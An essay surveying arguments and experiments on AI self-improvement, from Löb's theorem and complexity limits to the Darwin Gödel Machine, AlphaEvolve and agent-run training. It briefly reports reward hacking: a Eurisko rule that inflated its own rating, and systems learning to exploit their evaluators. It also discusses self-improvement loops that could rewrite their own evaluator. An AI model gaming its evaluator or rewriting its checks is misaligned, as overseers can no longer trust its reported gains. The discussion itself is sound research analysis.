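The agent can't prove step 2 within T. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. If T proved that conditional for every S, it would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

A stronger proof system can prove that T is sound, so an agent with the stronger system can safely build a successor that uses T. But this successor can only approve a descendant with a system weaker than T, so each generation would reason in a weaker system than its parent, although self-improvement is supposed to make each generation stronger. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

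The obstacle seems to affect the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is useful. But finding rewrites sooner is useful only if the rewrites are good. To prove that in general, the machine would have to prove that whatever follows from its axioms is true, which Löb's theorem rules out if the axioms are consistent. The optimality theorem still holds, because it covers only rewrites that the machine proves useful, but there may be far fewer of these than the examples suggest.

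All this follows from the demand for certainty. People trust the conclusions they will reach tomorrow without a proof that their reasoning is sound, and an agent that accepted strong evidence could do the same. The reason to want more than strong evidence is that risk accumulates over a long chain of changes. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goal, a million changes have a 63% chance of corrupting it at least once.

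### Wiedermann's argument from computability

In 2012 the Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used the theory of computation to argue against superintelligence itself. He assumes that any thinking system interacts with its environment, develops over generations and has no fixed time limit. A classical Turing machine, which receives all its input at the start and keeps nothing between runs, meets none of these assumptions. Wiedermann instead models a thinking system as an endless series of finite machines, each inheriting some internal states from the one before. The series need not follow any algorithm. This model is equivalent to a Turing machine that receives extra information, called *advice*, which depends only on how much input it has read so far. The advice may be something no program could compute.

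In theory, such systems are more powerful than any ordinary computer. With the right advice, they can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can do for all programs. More advice lets them solve more problems, which gives an infinite hierarchy with many levels above the human one. This seems to favour superintelligence, but the proof establishes only that suitable advice exists, and there is no known way to obtain it.

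Wiedermann then proposes, as a thesis rather than a theorem, an upper limit for human-level intelligence: the class of problems known as Σ₂, roughly those that a search could settle if it had correct answers about which programs stop. Some of these problems are beyond any growth in computing power. One example is the busy beaver problem, which is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with k internal states can take before it stops, starting from a blank tape. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the record for five states, 47,176,870 steps, is the maximum. For six states, Wiedermann gives a figure of more than 10²⁸⁷⁹. The maximum grows faster than any computable function of k, so even exponentially better computers would not keep up with it. Wiedermann concludes that machines will never solve problems of a fundamentally different kind from those that people can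 solve.

The mathematics of the busy beaver is correct, but Wiedermann sets an unusual standard for superintelligence, the ability to solve problems that people couldn't solve even in principle. Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to be much better than people at what people do. Wiedermann grants that future systems will solve problems within human reach "substantially faster and more reliably". Designing AI systems is within human reach, so his argument doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

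A more recent result, which Chen and colleagues summarise in their survey, has the same weakness. Under its assumptions, a system that revises itself internally a finite number of times stays in the same class of computational power. To reach a higher class, it would need something like reliable access to an outside source of uncomputable answers. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that internal revision permits "recursively self-improving" systems but not "unboundedly self-improving" ones. The distinction is useful, but these classes, like algorithmic complexity, do not measure speed or skill, so a system could overtake all human researchers without leaving its class.

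### Learning programs that ran out of steam

The strongest sceptical evidence of the period was the failure of earlier attempts at machine self-improvement. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), John Storrs Hall reviews what researchers called the *bootstrap fallacy*, the supposed mistake of thinking that a machine could learn to improve itself without limit. His account begins with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name and listed self-improvement among its seven topics. Over the next half century, programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area defined in advance, and programs with a general design "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

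The most famous cases were two programs by the American researcher Douglas Lenat. AM, from the 1970s, started with basic mathematical concepts and used rules of thumb to modify them and look for interesting new ones. It rediscovered much of elementary mathematics and then stalled. Its successor, Eurisko, could also modify the rules of thumb, which made it one of the first serious attempts at a program that improves its own ability to improve, but it stalled too. Hall finds it ironic that people cited these two programs as proof of the fallacy, since they had come closest to the kind of learning that everyone wanted.

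Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed AM's success to its programming language, in which small changes to a short program often produced a meaningful mathematical idea. As the ideas grew more complicated, random changes increasingly produced nonsense. Eurisko also had a problem with its evaluator. Lenat eventually found that one rule had reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture.

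Hall asks whether there is a level of capability, which he calls *universality*, at which a program can improve itself without limit. The term comes from an analogy with computers, since any computer above a fairly low threshold can run any program. A human-level AI might not have universality. People might build a machine as clever as themselves, and that machine might build another, without either being able to build a cleverer one. Speed doesn't guarantee universality either, because a machine that thinks a thousand times faster could still reach the same ceiling, only sooner.

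Hall gives three arguments against universality. First, no animal has it, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Second, no program had shown it. Third, every learner needs built-in preferences for some explanations over others. Strong preferences make learning fast but limit what can be learned, while weak ones make it too slow for large problems.

Hall nevertheless concludes that universality is possible. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, yet it didn't stall at single-celled life the way AM stalled. His main example is science, where individuals get stuck in their habits of thought, but the community as a whole tries many different ones and shows no sign of reaching a limit. A machine of human intelligence could be copied to form such a community. Because a takeoff would then need many machines at the level of research scientists, Hall thinks it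 would be slower than others imagined.

The argument from science is persuasive only up to a point, because a scientific community can keep learning at a steady or falling rate. It also learns by experiment, so it is a poor model for a program that has only its own code to work with. Hall also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of the field. In fact, programming was one of the first jobs that AI did well. By May 2026 an AI model was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and tools, according to a company essay that Chen and colleagues cite.

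### Replacing the proof with a benchmark

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues had built self-improving programs without proofs, using a method called the success-story algorithm. A program made changes to itself and occasionally checked whether it had collected reward faster since the changes than before them. If it hadn't, it undid them. Schmidhuber preferred proof because testing can take too long. In the most general setting, an agent has a single life and a choice may have effects until the end of it, so a full test of one behaviour would leave no time to use the result.

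This problem largely disappears if one can copy the agent and reset its surroundings. A coding agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools for editing and running code, can try to fix the same hundred bugs after every change to its software. Zhang and colleagues find that working systems have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical checks.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It is named after the earlier Gödel machine, but it tests changes to its code instead of requiring proof that they will help. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with a single agent. In each round it picks an agent, which examines records of its own failures and rewrites its own code. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it still works.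 Because the archive includes mediocre agents as well as good ones, a change that looks useless at first can lead to a better agent later. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

A control version, in which the original agent made all the changes, did worse. This suggests that better agents were better at improving agents, and is some evidence that improvements compounded. But the language model inside every agent stayed the same, so only the surrounding code could improve. The researchers also chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

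AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from the same year, improves other programs instead of itself. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Language models propose edits, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for further edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method needed 49. It also sped up a piece of code used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%.

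Chen and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and helps train new ones, so the loop is real. But halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and each saving makes the next model faster to train, not more capable. People still have to find the problems and write the scoring functions.

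### Four rounds of training without a researcher

Amazon's *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets agents run part of a language model's training. The experiment used a 30-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron and covered post-training, the stage that follows the main training run and shapes how a model solves problems. The evaluator was the public leaderboard of a contest of logic puzzles, such as finding the hidden rule behind a series of changes to binary digits.

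In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same human-written code. One reran the baseline to measure random variation, and the others each explored a different idea, such as a new mixture of data. They edited the code, launched training runs, repaired failures and reported their results. Another agent then wrote the research plan for the next round. The process took several weeks, and no person intervened.

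| Round | What the agents worked on | Internal test | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-written starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining improvements and measuring noise | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | The model's weakest type of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Rebalancing the data to help on the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of roughly 4,000. In round 3 the agents had raised the internal test score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The system then looked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system had noticed that its own measure was misleading and "changed what counted as evidence".

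This is impressive automated research, but the system had considerable help with that discovery. Under its instructions, which no agent could alter, the leaderboard was already authoritative and the system had to watch for a gap between the two scores. People had also set the order in which it moved from a weaker evaluator to a stronger one. The leaderboard score may be slightly too high, since the system used the leaderboard to choose between recipes and the last two gains were only 0.01 each, though human contestants could use the leaderboard in the same way. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the campaign only once, on one model and one benchmark.

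The experiment was also less recursive than it sounds, because the improved model did not become one of the agents that ran the next round. Each round started from the original code rather than the previous round's best model, and only the research plan carried over. In an earlier design, specialised agents had built on each other's half-finished work, as a human team would. That design failed because unnoticed random differences accumulated along with the intended changes.

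A milder form of Schmidhuber's problem returns when tests need a lot of compute. A training run for a small model of about 124 million parameters can take five minutes, so it is easy to repeat the run and average out the noise. With 30 billion parameters, each repeat requires another full-scale training run. Shi and colleagues have also used the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but they had no human result to compare it with.

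### Gains follow the evaluator

The modern systems share a structure. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compares four methods for improving agents and divides the process into seven operations: select a parent, run it, analyse what happened, propose a change, optionally validate it, decide whether to admit it, and record the outcome. The admission step, which the paper calls the "gate", serves the same purpose as the target theorem in the Gödel machine.

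Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first, since they never accept a false proof. Tests and other results of running code come second because they are dependable but can miss errors. Learned judges, such as a language model that grades answers, come third because they make mistakes that the system being evaluated can learn to exploit. A model's own confidence is the weakest signal. The gains demonstrated across the survey follow this ranking, with AlphaEvolve near the top and systems that try to judge the importance of scientific ideas near the bottom.

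In one cited experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly rephrased what they already had. When they were given a single outside check in the third round, they began adding new content again.

Chen and colleagues describe the link between evaluators and gains as a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law", and it could have other causes. Tasks with good automatic tests, such as programming and mathematics, also have plentiful training data and experiments that are easy to run, so systems might improve faster on them anyway. A sound evaluator is also not enough on its own. In one study of training on code, where tests determined the reward, the success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Still, the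 experiment with the outside check changed only the feedback, and that change produced the difference in results.

The evidence shows that a program can make useful changes to itself without first proving that they will help. Tests have repeatedly been enough, even for changes whose benefits nobody could have deduced from axioms. Proof is still valuable for narrower questions, such as whether a faster piece of code gives the same results as the old one. These questions are much easier than proving how a rewrite will affect a program's entire future, as the Gödel machine must.

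Whether *safe* self-improvement needs proof is less clear. Today's systems make dozens of changes, not millions, and people can inspect the result and restore an earlier version. The systems also can't alter the rules by which they improve. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a LessWrong post about research on self-trusting agents, suggests aiming for such a "fixed meta level", under which the AI could still become very powerful. The Löbian obstacle would matter less there, because the system would never have to approve a new version of its own approval procedure. It could matter again in a *closed loop*, where an improvement process generates, checks and adopts its own changes without human review, if that process could also rewrite its evaluator. Nobody has tested whether a system's goals would survive a million unsupervised changes, and a good benchmark score is little evidence that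 they would.

Self-improving systems still need some way to certify that a change is an improvement, and this now causes much of the difficulty. A fixed evaluator becomes less reliable as systems learn to exploit it, so researchers have started to improve evaluators along with the systems they judge. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) evolves its agents and their evaluators together. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a training system that revises its own diagnostic tools when they prove inadequate, and reports better results on a software task than a human-engineered set-up. Chen and colleagues count at least five independent versions of this approach in 2026 and consider it an open question whether any of them avoids reinforcing its own mistakes.

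The choice of what to work on is the hardest part of AI research to evaluate. In one test, twelve leading models judged the soundness of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference, and were consistently too optimistic. Even a reliable judge would assess only the proposals it was given. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can keep improving by the standard of an accurate evaluator while working on a question that is no longer worth answering.

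## Computational hardness as a limit on self-improvement

A system with a reliable evaluator can recognise a better version of itself, but it still has to find one. The P versus NP problem, the best-known open question in computer science, concerns this gap between checking an answer and finding it. In 2012 the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the gap to argue against Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion.

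Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size n of the input. *P* is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. *NP* is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. In 3-SAT, a standard example, the input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition requires that at least one of three given variables have the value stated for it, and the problem is to determine whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. Checking one assignment is quick, but there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. 3-SAT is also *NP-complete*, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists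 believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open on 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). These classes are defined by the *worst case*, so an algorithm counts as fast only if it is fast on every input.

### McDermott's theorem about extendible methods

Chalmers had argued that AI could pass the human level if people built it by an *extendible method*, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objected that no method is extendible without limit. McDermott's *Theorem (informal statement)*, a report from the same year, states that no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense exist unless P = NP.

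The theorem depends on McDermott's definition of an extendible method, which produces a new program in each round. Each program must solve, in polynomial time, every instance of some NP-complete problem up to a certain size, and that size must grow from round to round.

Suppose the program from round k of self-improvement solves every 3-SAT problem with up to 10 × k variables. Anyone could then solve a 500-variable problem by running 50 rounds and using the resulting program. If each round takes polynomial time, the whole procedure is a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and P = NP. So if P and NP differ, no self-improvement method can meet both conditions.

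McDermott's reasoning is fine, but his definition is far too demanding. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute made this reply in their chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, agreeing that P probably differs from NP but pointing out that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott had accepted the rebuttal. People can't solve every large 3-SAT problem either, so McDermott's standard doesn't separate human ability from superhuman ability. No progress in AI so far has required a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

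Chalmers replied that his argument needs extendible methods only to get from human-level AI to something slightly better, and that "small finite extendibility is enough" for that step. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods instead of extending the old one indefinitely. P ≠ NP is a statement about inputs that grow without limit, so it can't rule out a method that works for a hundred rounds and then stops working.

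The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, like Wiedermann, made an argument about computational classes. Chalmers similarly replied that if human minds are computable, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class.

These replies do not answer McDermott's point that Chalmers had not shown that any existing method could be extended far enough, and Muehlhauser admitted that his and Salamon's reply did not cover everything in McDermott's article. But how far a method can be extended is an empirical question, and P ≠ NP does not help answer it.

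### What a thousandfold speed-up gains

Hardness results still seem to suggest that extra ability helps little with difficult problems. A computer that performs a billion steps a second completes 10¹⁵ steps in just under twelve days.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest n in 10¹⁵ steps | Largest n on a machine 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| n² | about 32 million | 1 billion |
| n³ | 100,000 | 1 million |
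| 1.618ⁿ | 71 | 86 |
| 2ⁿ | 49 | 59 |

If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with each extra unit of size, a thousandfold speed-up increases the largest problem a computer can solve in a given time by only about ten units, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, and a millionfold speed-up increases it by about twenty.

But the largest solvable instance is a poor measure of ability. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, which makes it about 160 million times as fast as the project. That speedup would let an exhaustive search cover only 27 more variables in the same time, yet the being would far surpass any existing research organisation.

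The third row of the table describes a real algorithm for 3-SAT, which Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, explains that its running time grows with powers of the golden ratio, roughly 1.618, instead of powers of 2. (The table ignores a further factor for the length of the formula.) It handles 71 variables where exhaustive search handles 49. Exhaustive search would need a machine about four million times as fast to handle the extra 22 variables.

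### Yampolskiy's limits and the convergence theory

Yampolskiy, who collected many possible limits on self-improvement in 2015, wrote that if P differs from NP, certain problems will always remain only approximately solvable, and any better solutions will come from more hardware, "not higher intelligence". The first claim is reasonable if it refers to large instances in the worst case. The second doesn't follow, as the 1985 algorithm illustrates. P ≠ NP rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, but it leaves plenty of room for faster algorithms that still take more than polynomial time, and for better approximations.

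Some of Yampolskiy's limits are beyond dispute, such as the physical limits on computation. Some tasks also have a ceiling. Checkers, for example, has been solved, and no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play. But these limits don't imply that growth ends near the human level.

Other items on the list are worst-case results or conjectures. Theorists have proved that for some hard problems, having the solution to a smaller version does not, in general, make the larger one easier. But engineers reuse old solutions all the time, because their problems are rarely the worst cases, so the result may not limit a system that starts every round from its previous version.

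Yampolskiy also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A search through all possible minds would therefore have nothing to guide it. But real problems are not an even sample of all possible problems, and AI designers have much evidence about what has worked before.

His "Munchausen obstacle" is more speculative. A system may become harder to understand as it improves, and if this outpaces the growth in its ability to understand, it can no longer analyse itself. This has mattered less for modern AI than one might have expected. Researchers have improved large language models even though nobody understands their billions of weights in detail.

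Yampolskiy also predicts that all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence will arrive at the same software architecture, whatever program they start from. He calls this *convergence theory*. If intelligence has an upper limit, he reasons, many systems will reach it by different routes, then shorten their source code to gain speed until they discover the smallest program with that level of ability. He expects this program to resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to shorter ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so the end point would have to be a practical approximation.

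Yampolskiy acknowledges that the systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach the maximum, or if the systems specialise in different environments. He also predicts that their goals will converge, because nearly any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and preserve itself. This argument is too weak to support his prediction, since two systems can both seek resources for incompatible purposes.

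Yampolskiy introduces the theory under a heading that includes the word "theorem", but he calls it an intuition and offers no proof. The step from speed to short code is also doubtful, because the shortest program for a task can be extremely slow, and programmers often make software faster by making it longer. The theory remains untested because no present system is known to be near an upper limit of intelligence.

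### Wang's fast self-improver

In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) tried to show that self-improvement can be fast. The model contains a finite set of programs, each of which generates other programs in the set with fixed probabilities. The system starts with one program, which generates a candidate. If the candidate has a better score, it replaces the current program and generates the next candidate. The search ends when it reaches the program with the best score.

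The score is the expected number of steps needed to reach the best program. In one of Wang's examples, program 3 generates the best program a quarter of the time, so it would need four steps on average by itself. But it also generates program 2 a quarter of the time, and program 2 generates the best program three times in four. Switching to program 2 whenever it appears makes the system better at searching, which cuts the average from 4 steps to about 2.7.

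Wang then simulated random sets of up to 1,048,576 programs, in which nearly every program could generate only 10 to 100 others. The average number of steps needed to reach the best program grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. Random guessing would take about a million attempts in the largest set. All 100 test runs on a set of that size reached the best program.

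However, the efficiency comes mostly from the score. Calculating it requires already knowing which program is best and how likely every program is to generate every other. Wang says this calculation takes longer than checking all the programs one by one. A randomly connected network has short routes between most points, and the system is given a score that identifies them. A real system would have to estimate how good each candidate is at producing further improvements, and the estimates would contain errors. Wang leaves that problem open. His result supports the possibility of efficient self-improvement, but only given a nearly perfect evaluator.

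### Problems that are hard only in the worst case

A signal that takes less computation than Wang's score is often good enough, especially if an approximate answer will do. In a 3-SAT problem where every condition involves three different variables, setting each variable by a coin toss meets 87.5% of the conditions on average, because a condition fails only if all three of its variables come out wrong, which happens one time in eight. In 1997 the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing even slightly more than this for every such problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even when a perfect solution exists. Yet SAT solvers routinely find perfect solutions to very large problems from chip design and software testing, because those problems have structure that the solvers can exploit.

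*Computational Complexity Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n × n board, a problem that a computer can solve in principle but that appears very hard in practice. Under suitable rules for the larger boards, solving it provably takes exponential time. Nobody has worked out perfect play even on the ordinary 8 × 8 board. AlphaZero still became far stronger than any person, because beating its opponents did not require perfect play.

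The most relevant case is the training of neural networks. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Networks with billions of weights can still be trained, although this result, taken as a practical limit, would have suggested otherwise. Training reduces the error step by step and doesn't look for a perfect fit. Researchers can also use a larger network than the examples require, which makes good settings easier to find, and their data have real-world regularities and aren't chosen to make training fail.

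No complete theory yet explains why this works as well as it does. The theorem is correct, but it has not prevented forty years of progress in the activity it describes. Further progress may still need enormous amounts of computing power, even with training methods that avoid the worst case.

### Hardness theorems that AI has proved

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its models of the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns a network in which every point must get a colour from a fixed palette. Each link has a rule that allows exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by picking a colour for one point and following the links, trying another colour if this leads to a contradiction. The problem gets hard when a few rules have to fail. The conjecture, now a theorem,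 is that with a large enough palette it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which 99% of the rules can hold together from networks in which fewer than 1% can. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) explains that the problem can be extremely hard even for someone who will accept a poor approximation.

Hardness results for approximation weaken the reply that approximate answers are always easy to compute. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that for a whole range of optimisation problems, it is now known to be NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation technique. One of them is Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more.

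The limit applies to every algorithm, including the model that proved the theorem. But it only limits the performance an algorithm can guarantee, and an algorithm may do much better than 87.8% on the networks people have in practice.

The proof's discovery is itself evidence about worst-case hardness. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-complete for the usual formal systems, so no known method finds short proofs efficiently in every case. The model found this one anyway, and the proof checker Lean verified a version of it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A system that only recombined familiar techniques would probably not have found it.

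Later that month AI also disproved a hardness conjecture. According to the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October that this is false, and Cook notes that Anthropic has published a proof too. For any positive number ε, however small, there is an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 2^(εn). With ε = 0.01, the running time would eventually double only once every hundred extra variables.

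Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment, as exhaustive search does, unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The algorithm will therefore not solve any real 3-SAT problem faster, even though a famous hardness assumption has turned out to be false.

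Likewise, a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT with similarly huge constants would prove that P = NP and so remove the premise of McDermott's theorem, without making any AI system more capable. A problem's complexity class can overstate or understate how hard it is in practice, and Yampolskiy himself warned that the usual notation hides constant factors.

Some of the new results are faster algorithms for work that AI systems do constantly. Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication, and Aaronson lists a method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. For n = 10,000, n^2.25 is 10⁹, while the schoolbook method takes about 10¹² steps. But the earlier record-setting methods had such large constant factors that nobody used them in practice, and this one may have the same problem.

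### Optimal answers, prediction and codes

Complexity theory limits what a very capable AI could do. Unless P = NP, it could not guarantee the best possible timetable, delivery route or chip layout for every large problem. The same limit applies to its own design, since there is no efficient general method for finding the smallest network that fits a set of data. A self-improving system would therefore have to accept successors without knowing whether they are the best possible, but an intelligence explosion requires only that each successor be better than the last.

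Some limits on prediction don't depend on whether P equals NP. No method can predict the result of every program much faster than by running it, though there can be good shortcuts for particular systems. Yampolskiy applies this to self-improvement, arguing that an agent can't in general know what it will think without thinking it first. We also can't in general know the result of a training run without doing the run, although we can predict some averages from smaller runs.

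Exponential growth matters most in codebreaking. If the best attack on a cipher is to try every key, a machine a thousand times as fast can break keys ten bits longer in the same time, and the defender can cancel the advantage by adding ten bits. But nobody has proved that trying every key is the best attack on the ciphers in common use. Proving P ≠ NP would not prove this either, because P ≠ NP concerns only the worst cases, and a secure cipher requires almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

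In August 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the closest vector problem is hard even to approximate, as Aaronson mentions in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. The problem is to find the point of a regular high-dimensional grid nearest to a given location. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, connects it with post-quantum cryptography, the design of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The theorem is encouraging for those codes but does not prove them secure, because it concerns the worst case. It also does not prevent attackers from exploiting faulty software or deceiving the people who hold the keys.

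By late November there were rumours that AI models had secretly solved problems too dangerous to publish. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports them, along with a warning that a solution to P versus NP would endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets. The warning holds only for a proof that P = NP with an algorithm fast enough to use. Such an algorithm would also make AI design much easier, because it could search directly for small networks that fit the data. A proof that P ≠ NP would break no codes and would leave the prospects for an intelligence explosion roughly unchanged. People face the same computational limits and have kept improving AI within them, so the prospects depend on how much more work each further improvement takes.

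## Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments, and the problem of measuring intelligence

If AI systems can take over the work of improving AI, their gains might build up into an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers in 2010 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 tried to work out whether this would happen. Both treated intelligence as a quantity that grows, but neither had a way to measure it, and the answer can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence.

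### From AI to AI++

Chalmers defines three levels. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average person. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
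3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timetable is cautious. Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Premise 2 relies on the extendible methods that McDermott attacked. Premise 3 is a more careful form of Good's argument.

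Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater. The proviso makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. If an AI+ knew how to build its successor but couldn't get the chips, this wouldn't refute the argument, because Chalmers counts resource limits as defeaters. Predicting an explosion therefore requires a separate argument that chips, energy and money will not run short.

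An attendee who wrote about one of Chalmers's talks for the IEET, a technology think tank, complained that Chalmers would not define any of the three levels. The published article defines them, but only by comparison with people and mice. For most of its argument, it assumes that some measure of intelligence assigns every system a number. That assumption fits today's models poorly. Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* how an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which no person had managed to do. But a model can do that and still be worse than an ordinary person at learning a new job, so it would be hard to say whether such a model is AI+.

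Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create systems that program better still. It also requires other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to improve along with it. If they don't, programming skill could explode without much effect on anything else. This is a real possibility with current training methods, which work best where a computer can check the answers.

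### Why the gains must not shrink

Chalmers argues by induction from AI+ to AI++. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. Every later system must be more intelligent than its own creator by at least δ, so enough steps will reach any level of intelligence.

McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can converge. Chalmers replied that the definition rules this out, since no step may be smaller than δ. That is correct, but a definition can't guarantee that anyone will be able to build the next system. That guarantee has to come from his *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

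Chalmers describes how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, intelligence never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting level, even with compounding. With a steady 10% gain, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point.

Gains can also shrink without putting an upper limit on intelligence. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to grow a hundredfold. In practice this would look like stagnation. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, as Chalmers notes, but the gains can't shrink too much before AI reaches superintelligence.

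Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is the computer pioneer Alan Turing. Chalmers writes that the difference between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad gives two good reasons to doubt this evidence. First, it comes from a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth generation. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

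A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher", someone better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI design may be different, since designers can change the machine while teachers have to work with the human brain. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish that an intelligence explosion would happen.

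Chalmers considered the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it.

### An AI that understands its own design

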